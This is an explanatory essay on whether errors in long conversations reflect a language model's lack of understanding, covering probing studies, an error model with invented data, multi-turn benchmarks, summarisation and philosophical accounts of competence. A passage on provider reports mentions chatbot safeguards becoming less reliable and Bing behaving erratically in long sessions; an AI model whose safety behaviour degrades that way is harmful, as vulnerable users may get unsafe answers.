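Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used the two tasks from the 2023 "Lost in the Middle" experiment, with 100 key-value pairs of random strings or 30 documents. At each layer of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to identify which pair or document contained the answer. On the string task, the best probe was almost perfect wherever the correct pair appeared, even when the model gave the wrong string or said the key was missing. On the document task, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's own answers. Lu and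 colleagues call this gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's "know but don't tell".

The phrase overstates the evidence. The probes identified only the answer's location, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document is different from using it. Picking one of 30 documents may also be easier than writing the answer. Still, the results make it unlikely that the models had lost track of the needed text altogether. Models tended to be less accurate for positions that the probes could identify only in later layers, which suggests that finding the text late leaves the model less opportunity to use it.

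*Legible Failures* (2026) used prompts that matched names with attributes, and found that probes could often read the right attribute from a model's activations when the model had just given a wrong one. On wrong answers, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing among the attributes in the prompt. The information they read could also change the answer, since shifting the model's activations towards the attribute the probe had read raised the model's accuracy by an average of 17 points across eight models.

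*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) argues that even a probe that finds the right answer in a model's internal numbers doesn't show where the model's own processing fails. It gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1, and the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right. The model chooses the answer with the higher score, so it always answers 0. A probe of its internal numbers would be right on every error. The scores also contain the right answer, since answer 1 scores −1 only when it is right, so the model hasn't lost the information before producing its scores but has ranked the answers wrongly.

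Ravulapalli and Chadha used 193 errors by the small model Pythia-1.4B to test whether information is lost in the last step, where the model turns its internal activations into output scores. A classifier given only the output scores identified the right answer in 18.1% of cases, compared with 14.0% for one given the activations just before them. They therefore found no sign of such a loss, though both classifiers had little training data.

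In the planet example, a probe that detected "no tilt" at turn 40 would suggest that the model had not completely lost the stipulation, but would not explain why it answered with Earth's summers. An answer that starts from "no tilt" and drifts back to June and December is a weak sign of a retrieval problem. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) switched off the attention heads that find and copy earlier text, and gives examples in which the model lost track of names, format requirements or its own reasoning partway through. The other models in that study tended to make simpler conceptual errors.

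### When the transcript makes a model look better

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with understanding when it has copied an answer from earlier in the conversation. Suppose the questioner explains at turn 12 that both hemispheres have summer near the planet's closest approach to its star, or the model works this out after several hints. When the questioner asks about summer at turn 40, the model only has to find and rephrase that explanation. Huang and colleagues saw models carry errors and habits of style from one answer to the next, and a good explanation can carry over just as easily.

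When Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier answers, about 15% of the successes on right-or-wrong tasks became failures. Not all of these failures involved copying, and some answers would have changed in any rerun.

Retesting in a fresh context reveals copying because the earlier explanation is absent, so a copied answer is right in the transcript and wrong in the fresh context. In the invented data, only 2 of the 58 correct answers fit this pattern, too few to distinguish from chance. Retesting only the errors, though tempting, would miss these cases and could inflate the score. A model that gets half the items right by luck in either version would get 50 of 100 right in the transcript and about 25 of the other 50 right on a single retest. The questioner would then credit it with 75, although its score in the fresh context is 50.

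Another way to detect copying is to change a condition so that the earlier explanation no longer works. If the planet's orbit becomes a circle and its tilt stays at zero, its distance from the star never changes and it has no seasons. A model that is repeating its explanation from turn 12 will still put summer at the closest approach, which a circular orbit doesn't have.

The questioner can also ask about a consequence that nobody has mentioned yet, such as whether the hot part of the year is longer or shorter than the cold part. A planet moves fastest when it is closest to its star, so the hot part is shorter. With an eccentricity of 0.3, the planet takes only about 31% of the year to travel the 180 degrees around its star centred on the closest approach. The model can't copy the answer from an explanation that says only when summer comes.

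## When is an interrogation transcript too long?

Questioners can use controls such as a fresh context to explain an error after it happens, but few will run every question of a forty-turn interrogation in five versions. They therefore also need a rough idea of how long a transcript can grow before its errors stop being good evidence of misunderstanding. No single number of tokens or turns works for every case, because the limit depends on the model, the questions and what the conversation contains. It also depends on how well the model understands the subject. If the model rarely misunderstands, even a small risk of losing track of a stipulation can cause most of its errors.

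### A simple model of the errors

Take a set of questions that each depend on one early stipulation. Let c be the model's error rate in a fresh context, and r(L) the chance that it loses the stipulation in a transcript of L tokens. "Losing" includes use failures here, since they too disappear in a fresh context. Let g be the chance that the default answer, the one the model gives without the stipulation, is right anyway. If these are independent, then

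error rate = c + (1 − c) × r(L) × (1 − g).

The first term covers questions the model gets wrong even in a fresh context, and the second covers questions it gets wrong only because it has lost the stipulation. With c = 0.05, r(L) = 0.10 and g = 0, the error rate is 5% + 9.5% = 14.5%.

We can call a transcript too long once the second term exceeds c. From then on, a wrong answer is more likely to come from the transcript than from a misunderstanding. This happens when

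r(L) > c / ((1 − c)(1 − g)).

| Error rate in a fresh context (c) | Limit for r(L) with g = 0 | Limit for r(L) with g = 0.5 | Share of errors that are conceptual at r(L) = 0.10, g = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 53% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 81% |

If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong in a fresh context, the transcript causes most of its errors once the model loses the stipulation more than 43% of the time. For a model that gets 5% wrong, the threshold is 5.3%. A forty-turn transcript can therefore be short enough for a weak model and too long for a strong one, even if both lose the stipulation equally often.

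The limit is a convention, and a questioner who wants at least 80% of the errors to be conceptual needs a stricter limit. For c = 0.05 and g = 0, r(L) must stay below 1.3%.

The value of g depends on the question. The poles get less light than the equator over a year, both on a planet without tilt and on Earth. A model that has lost the stipulation will still answer a question about this correctly, so g = 1 and the length of the transcript doesn't matter. For the question about when summer falls in each hemisphere, g is close to 0.

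This formula is a simple illustration, and its quantities are not really independent. A language model that has learned that seasons depend on tilt can also better identify the relevant parts of the transcript, so it probably misses the stipulation most often on the topics it has learned least well. The formula also doesn't account for earlier explanations that help the model answer questions it would get wrong in a fresh context. Because one mistake at turn 10 can cause several later answers to be wrong, ten errors in one transcript may have a single cause.

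### Estimating the loss for your own questions

The link between understanding and losing the stipulation does little harm if the questioner measures r(L) only on questions that the model gets right in a fresh context. Suppose the questioner has 316 items like the invented planets in the previous section, and the default answer to each is wrong. In a fresh context, the model gets 300 right and 16 wrong, so c is about 0.05. The limit c / (1 − c) is then 16/300, so the transcript is too long once it makes more than 16 of the 300 right answers wrong.

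To find that point, the questioner needs a forty-turn interrogation for each item, and another language model can play the questioner to produce them. The questioner then makes copies that stop after 4, 9, 19 and 39 turns, and asks the final question as the next turn in each copy. These results are invented:

| Version | Tokens in the context | Wrong out of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context, second run | 120 | 3 |
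| Turn 5 | 1,900 | 6 |
| Turn 10 | 4,200 | 9 |
| Turn 20 | 8,800 | 21 |
| Turn 40 | 18,000 | 45 |

In the second run in a fresh context, 3 answers changed by chance. Allowing for these raises the limit from 16 wrong answers to 19. If the number of wrong answers rises steadily between turns 10 and 20, it reaches 19 at about turn 18, when the context holds about 8,000 tokens.

That estimate is rough even with 300 items. A count of 21 at turn 20 is consistent with a true average of about 14 to 31, so the real limit could come well before turn 18 or after turn 20. The four longer versions also use about 10 million input tokens.

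A smaller test can still show that a particular length is safe. If the model answers all 56 items correctly at that length, the questioner can be about 95% confident that r(L) is below 5.3%. For a model with c = 0.01, the same confidence takes nearly 300 items, all answered correctly. Putting several stipulations in each transcript can reduce the number of transcripts needed, but errors within a transcript may share a cause, so 30 transcripts with ten stipulations each may give less information than 300 transcripts with one each.

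The added turns should resemble the real interrogation, because unrelated filler would make r(L) look too small. Testing recall would also underestimate r(L), because models can often state a condition that they fail to apply.

### From tokens to turns

The growth formula converts a limit in tokens into a number of turns:

turns = (limit − opening instructions) / tokens per turn.

A limit of 8,000 tokens allows 17 turns of 460 tokens each if there are no opening instructions. Adding 5,000 tokens of opening instructions reduces this to 6 turns. Without those instructions, the limit allows 3 turns if the system keeps 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per turn, or 38 if it keeps no reasoning and answers are shortened to 150 tokens, with the same 60-token questions.

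These conversions assume that every kind of token does the same harm. A discussion of Earth's seasons probably interferes more with a stipulation about tilt than standing instructions about tone do. Hidden reasoning might help, if it repeats the stipulation. A questioner who changes the model's reasoning settings, or moves to a system with long standing instructions, should therefore measure the loss again.

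### Ten turns of building a website

Published tests differ widely on when losses begin. In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had 20 models build websites in ten-turn dialogues. A simulated user might ask for a blog, then for "like" buttons on the comments, then for a new colour scheme. A program that can click through the finished site tests whether each feature works. These dialogues can easily exceed 100,000 tokens, more than five times the length of the planet transcript, in a quarter as many turns.

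The benchmark measures how much a model breaks as it goes along:

forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier tests passed at the end / earlier tests passed when the model first built the feature).

This is similar to r(L), because it counts only what the model got right at first. With text instructions, the rate was 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% for GPT-4o and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Usually, the model had overwritten old code while changing the same part of the site. Wu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the effect of a long context.

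GPT-4o's final website passed 56.0% of the tests. If each turn had the same number of tests and the same initial pass rate, about 69% of the tests passed when the model first built the features they cover. On that estimate, 31 of the 44 percentage points of failure came from features that never worked and 13 from features that the model later broke. By the standard above, ten turns were not too long for GPT-4o, since losses account for less than half of its failures.

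Claude Sonnet 4 had more trouble with length. It passed most tests in early turns, but its pass rate fell sharply in later ones. On 12 of the dialogues, Wu and colleagues limited how much it could write, which also keeps the history shorter:

| Condition | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Ten turns, limit of 30,000 tokens | 42.0% |
| Ten turns, limit of 20,000 tokens | 44.6% |
| Ten turns, limit of 10,000 tokens | 47.8% |
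| All requests in one message | 76.1% |

The tightest limit recovered 5.8 of the 34.1 points lost, and with only 12 dialogues even that gain could be chance. The limit also cut off 88% of the answers. Even so, nine earlier answers of nearly 10,000 tokens each made a very long history. The experiment didn't test a short history, so length could still explain much of the loss.

Other models did better over ten turns than when given everything at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.2% to 75.0%, and GPT-4o from 51.4% to 56.0%, perhaps because smaller steps are easier. So a long conversation doesn't always lower performance, even when it causes some forgetting.

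### Two hundred turns without a lost fact

Ma and Liu reported almost the opposite result in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (December 2025). They gave each model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name, and then sent 400 to 800 words of distracting text at every turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 correctly when they stopped its conversation at turn 142 for lack of time. A DeepSeek model recalled all 12 through 200 turns.

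However, the user asked at every turn for a summary or an answer that depended on the 12 facts, and GPT-4o often restated them word for word. By turn 142, the context could contain well over a hundred copies of the facts, including one in the previous answer. The stipulation about the planet's tilt, by contrast, may go unmentioned for 36 turns. The task also required almost no reasoning, as Ma and Liu point out.

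Twelve facts are also too few to establish a low rate of loss. Even if they were independent trials, a perfect score would be compatible with a true r(L) of up to 22%, four times the limit for a model with c = 0.05. The 142 turns don't provide 1,704 independent successes, because the model could copy each answer from the one before.

The lengths are uncertain too. Ma and Liu assumed that each turn took about 500 tokens and that DeepSeek's context window was large enough to hold the conversation. But the 400 to 800 words of distracting text in each turn come to roughly 530 to 1,070 tokens, so 200 turns of it could take up 107,000 to 213,000 tokens. If the conversation did overflow the window, the model could still have copied the facts from its recent summaries.

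The result is still useful as advice because it suggests that a model can maintain simple conditions for a very long time if it keeps repeating them.

A third study found a decline in much shorter conversations. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users talk to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in dialogues planned to last about seven turns on average. Every model's ratings fell as conversations grew longer, and ratings for completing the task fell more than ratings for adapting to the user. But the program that planned each dialogue set its length by estimating how many turns the task needed. Longer conversations probably had harder tasks, so the decline doesn't show that the extra turns caused the lower ratings.

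### Replacing the history with summaries

If a long history does harm, replacing it with a summary might help. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues) tested this in November 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on tasks such as repairing software, answering questions from Wikipedia and serving simulated customers. When a conversation reached a set length, the model wrote a summary, and the system started a new conversation with the original task and that summary. The total limits ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens.

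Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 comparisons. In a further test on two software benchmarks, the system summarised after every action. Opus 4.5 did at least as well as with its full history, while GPT 5.6 Sol lost 2.0 points on one benchmark and 3.3 on the other.

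Many of these tasks were short, which makes the results less impressive. On the Wikipedia questions, half of GPT 5.6 Sol's full histories were no longer than 10,000 tokens, so a limit of 48,000 changed nothing for most of them. GPT 5.6 Sol gained 4.4 points on one software benchmark at a setting where most tasks never triggered a summary, so some of the gains are probably chance. Smaller models were less robust. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% at the tightest limit, mainly because it wrote so much that it had too little room between summaries.

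The new conversation also always included the original task, so the model could not lose its most important instructions. Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries copied the task almost word for word and otherwise kept only what the model needed for its next steps. Summaries that gave the gist of everything that had happened worked less well.

That selection is difficult in an interrogation because nobody knows which earlier remark the next question will depend on. The paper gives an example of a task that summaries are bound to spoil: a model records a long series of coin tosses and then has to report one of them. An interrogator who says "At turn 12 you told me that the planet's year has one hot season" is making the same kind of request. The paper proposes storing the full record outside the context and letting the model search it. In an interrogation, this would add the search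 failures that affect memory systems.

### What providers say about long chats

In February 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that its Bing chatbot could become repetitive, or give unhelpful answers in the wrong tone, in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day because very long sessions could confuse the model. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap is now mainly of historical interest, since the model was much older and Microsoft was responding largely to erratic behaviour rather than to the model losing track of facts.

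OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The model might correctly suggest a crisis hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The model learned this behaviour in training, and it can degrade even when no statement in the transcript goes missing. Length may therefore also affect behaviour that a test of stipulations doesn't measure.

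OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported that, in tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives neither the starting rates nor the conversation lengths, so we can't derive a length limit from it.

Anthropic likewise warns in its developer guide that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, but it gives no threshold. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its programming tool Claude Code, recommends clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and writing a better first request that includes what the programmer has learned. According to this guide, starting over in this way almost always works better than continuing a long session full of corrections.

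Programmers can put everything they know into the new request because they want working code, but a questioner who did the same would give away the answer. For example, if the model has twice placed the summers half a year apart, the new conversation should repeat the stipulation but leave out the correction.

### When to restate and when to start afresh

Restating the conditions is the easier option, and it suits an interrogation in which later questions build on the model's earlier answers. The questioner should repeat all the conditions in their original words at regular intervals, for example every ten turns. This avoids hinting that tilt matters, as a reminder just before the question about summer would. If a condition has changed, the questioner should state that the new value replaces the old one. When the user in Ma and Liu's test changed the project's name partway through, GPT-4o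 pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

Restating earlier conditions reduces forgetting but may not eliminate it. In Wu and colleagues' website dialogues, repeating all earlier instructions cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. The rate fell to 0.4% when a program checked the site against every earlier instruction and the model then rewrote it. A questioner could ask the model to check its answer against each condition, but should do so in a copy of the conversation, because the request gives the model extra help.

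The invented scores from the previous section show how to judge whether restating the stipulation is enough. In a fresh context, the model got 91 of 100 items right and 9 wrong, so the limit for r(L) was 9/91, or about 10%. With the full transcript, it got 35 of those 91 wrong, or 38%, so the transcript was much too long. With the stipulation restated, it still got 9 of the 91 wrong, which is exactly at the limit, so the questioner would do better to start a fresh context.

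A questioner can also use a simple control question to detect problems during a single interrogation. They might set the length of the planet's day to 30 hours at turn 3, then ask at turns 10, 20 and 30, in a copy of the conversation, how many hours pass between one noon and the next. Almost any model can answer this in a fresh context, so a wrong answer is strong evidence that the transcript caused the error. A right answer is weaker evidence that the transcript is causing no problems, because the condition about tilt is harder to apply.

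It makes sense to start a new conversation when the model fails the control question, the transcript passes the measured limit, the subject changes, or the model has made a mistake that later answers might repeat. The new conversation should contain the current conditions, copied word for word rather than summarised by the model. If a question concerns something the model said earlier, the questioner can quote that passage and say where it comes from, but should otherwise leave out the model's old answers.

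In the planet example, a measured limit of 18 turns would mean splitting the forty turns into three conversations of 13 or 14 turns each. The model would process about 118,000 input tokens in total instead of 361,000, because it would no longer reprocess the early turns with every new question. Repeating the 60-token stipulation twice adds very little to the input.

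## Does losing track of a conversation count against understanding?

Suppose the controls show that a model answers with Earth's summers at turn 40 but gives the right answer in a fresh context. The cause of the error is fairly clear, but people can still disagree about what the error means. One questioner might say that the model understands seasons and merely lost track of a sentence. Another might say that a model that understood seasons wouldn't need such a short prompt.

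The first view is convincing if the question is whether the model can work out how seasons depend on tilt. It is less convincing if understanding includes using the right information when a question requires it. It is weakest for use failures, where the model has the stipulation and still doesn't apply it.

### Competence and performance

The first questioner relies on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that language in real situations. Chomsky wanted linguistic theory to describe an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distractions and lapses of attention. Real speech is affected by all of these, so it reflects competence only indirectly.

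The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is hard to follow, but it obeys the same rules as "the boy who the students recognized", and a reader with pencil and paper can work out who pointed out whom. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to finite memory, because the reader has to keep both the man and the boy in mind while reading about the students. A sentence like "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" can grow much longer without straining memory in this way.

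The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. Infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a support, so they seem to expect objects to fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone treats limited working memory and attention as superficial constraints of the same kind. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the necessary knowledge.

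*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models and lists context length among the factors that can affect performance. An error caused by a long transcript would then be a performance error, like a person losing track of a nested sentence.

### The argument for discounting the error

For the planet, the argument has four premises:

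1. The questioner wants to know whether the model can work out a planet's seasons from its tilt and orbit.
2. A model that can do this may still answer wrongly because the task makes some other demand on it.
3. Keeping track of a condition through 17,000 tokens of conversation is such a demand, and not part of working out seasons.
4. This demand caused the error.

If all four are true, the error is not evidence that the model can't work out seasons. The fresh context tests the fourth premise.

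The second has good experimental support. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test they asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, for example one ending in "that chair" and one ending in "that chairs". In another they asked nothing and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method generally gave better results, because the model didn't also have to interpret a question about grammar. The gap was larger for smaller models, and the effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested.

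They suggest that small models may find it difficult to keep using the result of a computation across intervening text, which is close to what the planet question demands. They also point out that a test with fewer demands isn't necessarily easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the same sums into a story changes its other demands. Similarly, a more complicated orbit would make the question about summer harder, while 36 more turns of conversation add other demands without changing the astronomy.

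The third premise is the most disputed. Hu and Frank say that memory and attention can be separate from the ability being tested, but they acknowledge that their idea of a task demand is informal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, are more precise. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they warn against "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that failing a task always means the system lacks the competence. They offer two ways to tell whether a demand is auxiliary.

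One test is whether a task's demand is conceptually independent of the ability being measured. Remembering a conversation seems to be independent of understanding its subject. An astronomer with severe amnesia might forget a planet's tilt within minutes and still explain its seasons perfectly whenever someone repeated the tilt.

The other test is to ask where in the system the failure arises. The demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts that don't contribute to success in normal circumstances. The case for the third premise is weaker by this test, because even in a fresh context the model needs attention to carry "no axial tilt" from the stipulation to the answer. In the experiment mentioned earlier, researchers switched off the heads that find and copy earlier text. The results suggest that some models also use those heads to keep track of their own reasoning, so the part that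 fails at turn 40 may be one that the model relies on whenever it reasons correctly.

A defender can reply that the relevant part of the model is working normally but the transcript is interfering with it. Millière and Rathkopf count interference as an auxiliary factor, and compare it to a bilingual child struggling with a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. A remark about Earth's 23-degree tilt could interfere in the same way. This reply is more convincing when the transcript is full of competing statements than when the model loses track of the stipulation among neutral filler.

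A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as auxiliary. Language models did well on analogy puzzles made from strings of letters, but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Both sides accepted that accuracy had fallen but disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability to reason by analogy.

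### Is memory part of understanding?

In the philosophy dissertation *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, Rancourt (2016) makes a strong case against the third premise. Rancourt argues that to understand a subject is to be able to extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions about that subject. On this view, having the information isn't enough, because a person may be unable to use it when it's needed. For example, someone trying to identify a fish with one eye on each side of its head may know that a flounder has both eyes on the same side, but not think of it at that moment.

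Extracting the information isn't enough for understanding either. A person can have in mind that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and still not conclude that Socrates is mortal. The fish example resembles a failure to retrieve information, and the Socrates example resembles a failure to use it. On Rancourt's account, both are failures of the ability that makes up understanding.

This account fits how people normally talk. As Rancourt observes, it sounds strange to say that someone understands a subject but can't tell what is relevant to it. The fresh-context control gave some evidence that tilt matters, and this account makes that a more serious problem, because finding what is relevant is part of the understanding the control is supposed to measure.

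One possible defence is that the transcript is outside the model, like a book. Rancourt doesn't count looking up a fact in a book as extracting information, because extraction applies only to what is already in perception or memory. But the model receives the entire transcript as input at every turn, which is more like having a page in front of one's eyes. The defence is stronger if compaction has removed the stipulation. If a separate search program failed to find it, the answer depends on whether that program counts as part of the system being tested.

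Even on this demanding view, one lapse doesn't show that a model understands nothing. Rancourt holds that understanding comes in degrees, depending on how many questions someone can answer, how central those questions are and how reliably the person answers them. How much is enough depends on the setting, just as a surface can be flat enough for a road but not for an air hockey table. A model that can work out seasons only in short prompts would have a narrower understanding than one that can also do so at turn 40.

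The account is also compatible with the first questioner's view. Rancourt treats a subject as a set of questions. "What happens to the seasons if a planet has no tilt?" is a question about seasons, while "What tilt did we agree on at turn 3?" is a question about the conversation. Answering correctly at turn 40 requires knowledge of both subjects, so a model that understands seasons well could still fail because it lost track of the conversation. To check whether the model knows what is relevant, the questioner could open a new conversation and ask what one would need to know about a planet to predict its summers. If the model names tilt and the shape of the orbit without a hint, the lapse at turn 40 is less likely to come from a gap in its knowledge of astronomy.

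Other accounts of understanding give less weight to memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes several in which people who understand something can do more than state it. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one. For the philosopher Stephen Grimm, understanding involves a kind of mental map of what depends on what, which lets a person predict how changing one part would affect the others. In the planet question, the questioner changes the tilt to zero and asks what follows. A model that fails to retrieve the chosen value might still be able to predict what each value would lead to, so the failure wouldn't count against this ability.

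Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping how the pieces of information in it fit together. A model that says at turn 12 that both hemispheres have summer at the same time, and at turn 40 that they don't, has given an incoherent explanation. But the model may no longer believe at turn 40 what it said at turn 12, if it has beliefs at all. The charge of incoherence is much stronger when both statements are in the same answer.

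Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan deny that understanding takes any special abilities beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. But Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to notice if it is a different colour. Their view therefore may not protect a forgetful model, even one that knows the explanation of seasons and has only lost track of a sentence. If the model describes Earth's summers whatever tilt it is given, it fails a similar test at turn 40, though it passes in a fresh context. The two questioners would still disagree about which result matters.

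### An exam with notes

A comparison with a human exam seems to favour the stricter questioner. Suppose an examiner tells a student at the start of a three-hour oral exam that a planet has no tilt, and near the end asks about its summers. If the student has no notes and describes Earth's seasons, the examiner would probably repeat the condition and ask again. The mistake is harder to excuse if the student has the condition on a sheet of paper. If the student reads it aloud and still says the northern and southern summers are half a year apart, most examiners would conclude that the student doesn't understand seasons.

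A model with the full transcript in its context is most like a student whose only notes are a complete transcript of the exam. Ordinary notes are short, contain what the student thought important, and are easy to turn back to. The model has a word-for-word record of more than 13,000 words, including any mistakes, and all of them compete for its attention.

People also tend to forget the exact words but remember the point, so a student would be unlikely to forget that the planet was imaginary. A model can repeat the stipulation perfectly and still answer as if the planet were Earth. Repeating the condition is therefore a good sign that a student has taken it in, but a much weaker sign that a model has.

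Understanding can also help people remember. Rancourt notes that experts recall important details more reliably because they notice what is important. If a student remembers the planet's 30-hour day but forgets its tilt, the examiner has some reason to suspect that the student never saw why tilt mattered. So even if memory isn't part of understanding, a memory lapse can be weak evidence of poor understanding.

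Whatever standard the examiner chooses should apply to both people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against disregarding human slips while requiring near-perfect answers from a model before crediting it with human-like competence. Test conditions must also match. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. In the planet example, a fair comparison would put people through the same forty turns.

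### An excuse that can fail

Another objection to the first questioner is that "it was only retrieval" could excuse any mistake. Chomsky's version of the distinction faces a similar objection, since he doubted that anyone would find a practical test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical. If nothing could show that a model lacks a competence, we learn very little from the claim that it has one.

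The fresh-context control answers this objection by making the excuse testable. If the model can work out seasons and only lost the stipulation, it should answer correctly in a fresh context that includes the stipulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with this ability passes the control 95% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time by luck. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to about 90%, and a failure lowers it to about 5%.

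Firestone gives two examples of such an excuse failing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. The other example is a 2018 study of image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million, and the researchers had ruled out blurred vision as an explanation.

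A defender can always propose another excuse, such as confusing wording in the fresh prompt. Firestone concedes that a more accommodating test might reveal an ability in Nim or the networks, but each control they fail leaves fewer superficial explanations for the failure. The questioner can limit these excuses by deciding in advance which controls to run and which results would count against the model.

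A pass shows that the model can draw the right conclusion from the stipulation, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Rancourt over whether understanding also requires finding the stipulation without help.

### Why use failures are the hard case

A defender can't explain a use failure by saying that the model lost the information. Remembering a sentence may be separate from understanding seasons, but drawing conclusions from that sentence is close to what most accounts mean by understanding. Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, calls this ability "cognitive control".

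The best defence of the model is that it draws the right conclusion in a fresh context, so something must be blocking an ability it has. The experiments with long filler showed that accuracy can fall sharply even when a model copies the evidence perfectly. Millière and Rathkopf describe a possible mechanism. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, learned a general method but still made mistakes because memorised answers interfered with it. They improved once further training removed those answers. In the planet example, "June to August" could be a memorised answer that overrides a working method. The networks were far simpler than a chat model, so this is only an analogy.

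But the question may be testing whether the model can resist the memorised answer. Hu and Frank list having to inhibit a response among the extra demands that can hide an ability in children, yet one of the four abilities they test is overriding an intuitive answer. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50. The question about a planet without tilt works the same way, because a model that only recites will describe Earth. The questioner set out to detect that failure, so it should not be excused on the grounds that the familiar answer is hard to resist.

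A similar problem arises when a model reasons too little. Millière and Rathkopf argue that failures under a tight limit on reasoning are poor evidence of incompetence, just as a student may be unable to solve a problem in their head but solve it on paper. Their argument is fair when someone else sets the limit, but in the experiment with Shakespeare's plays, the models on their own stopped checking their answers sooner. Knowing when an answer needs rechecking may be part of understanding a subject.

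The easier it is to cause a use failure, therefore, the more the failure should count against understanding. If the model ignores the tilt one turn after the questioner sets it, its grasp of seasons is fragile at best. If the model ignores the tilt only after repeating the wrong answer four times, interference is a more plausible explanation.

The choice of which failures to count can change a model's score considerably. In the earlier example with invented scores, counting only the 7 conceptual failures gives the model 93 out of 100 for understanding. Counting the 21 use failures as well lowers this to 72, and also counting the 14 retrieval failures lowers it to 58. Publishing all three figures would let readers who disagree about what counts as understanding use the same results.
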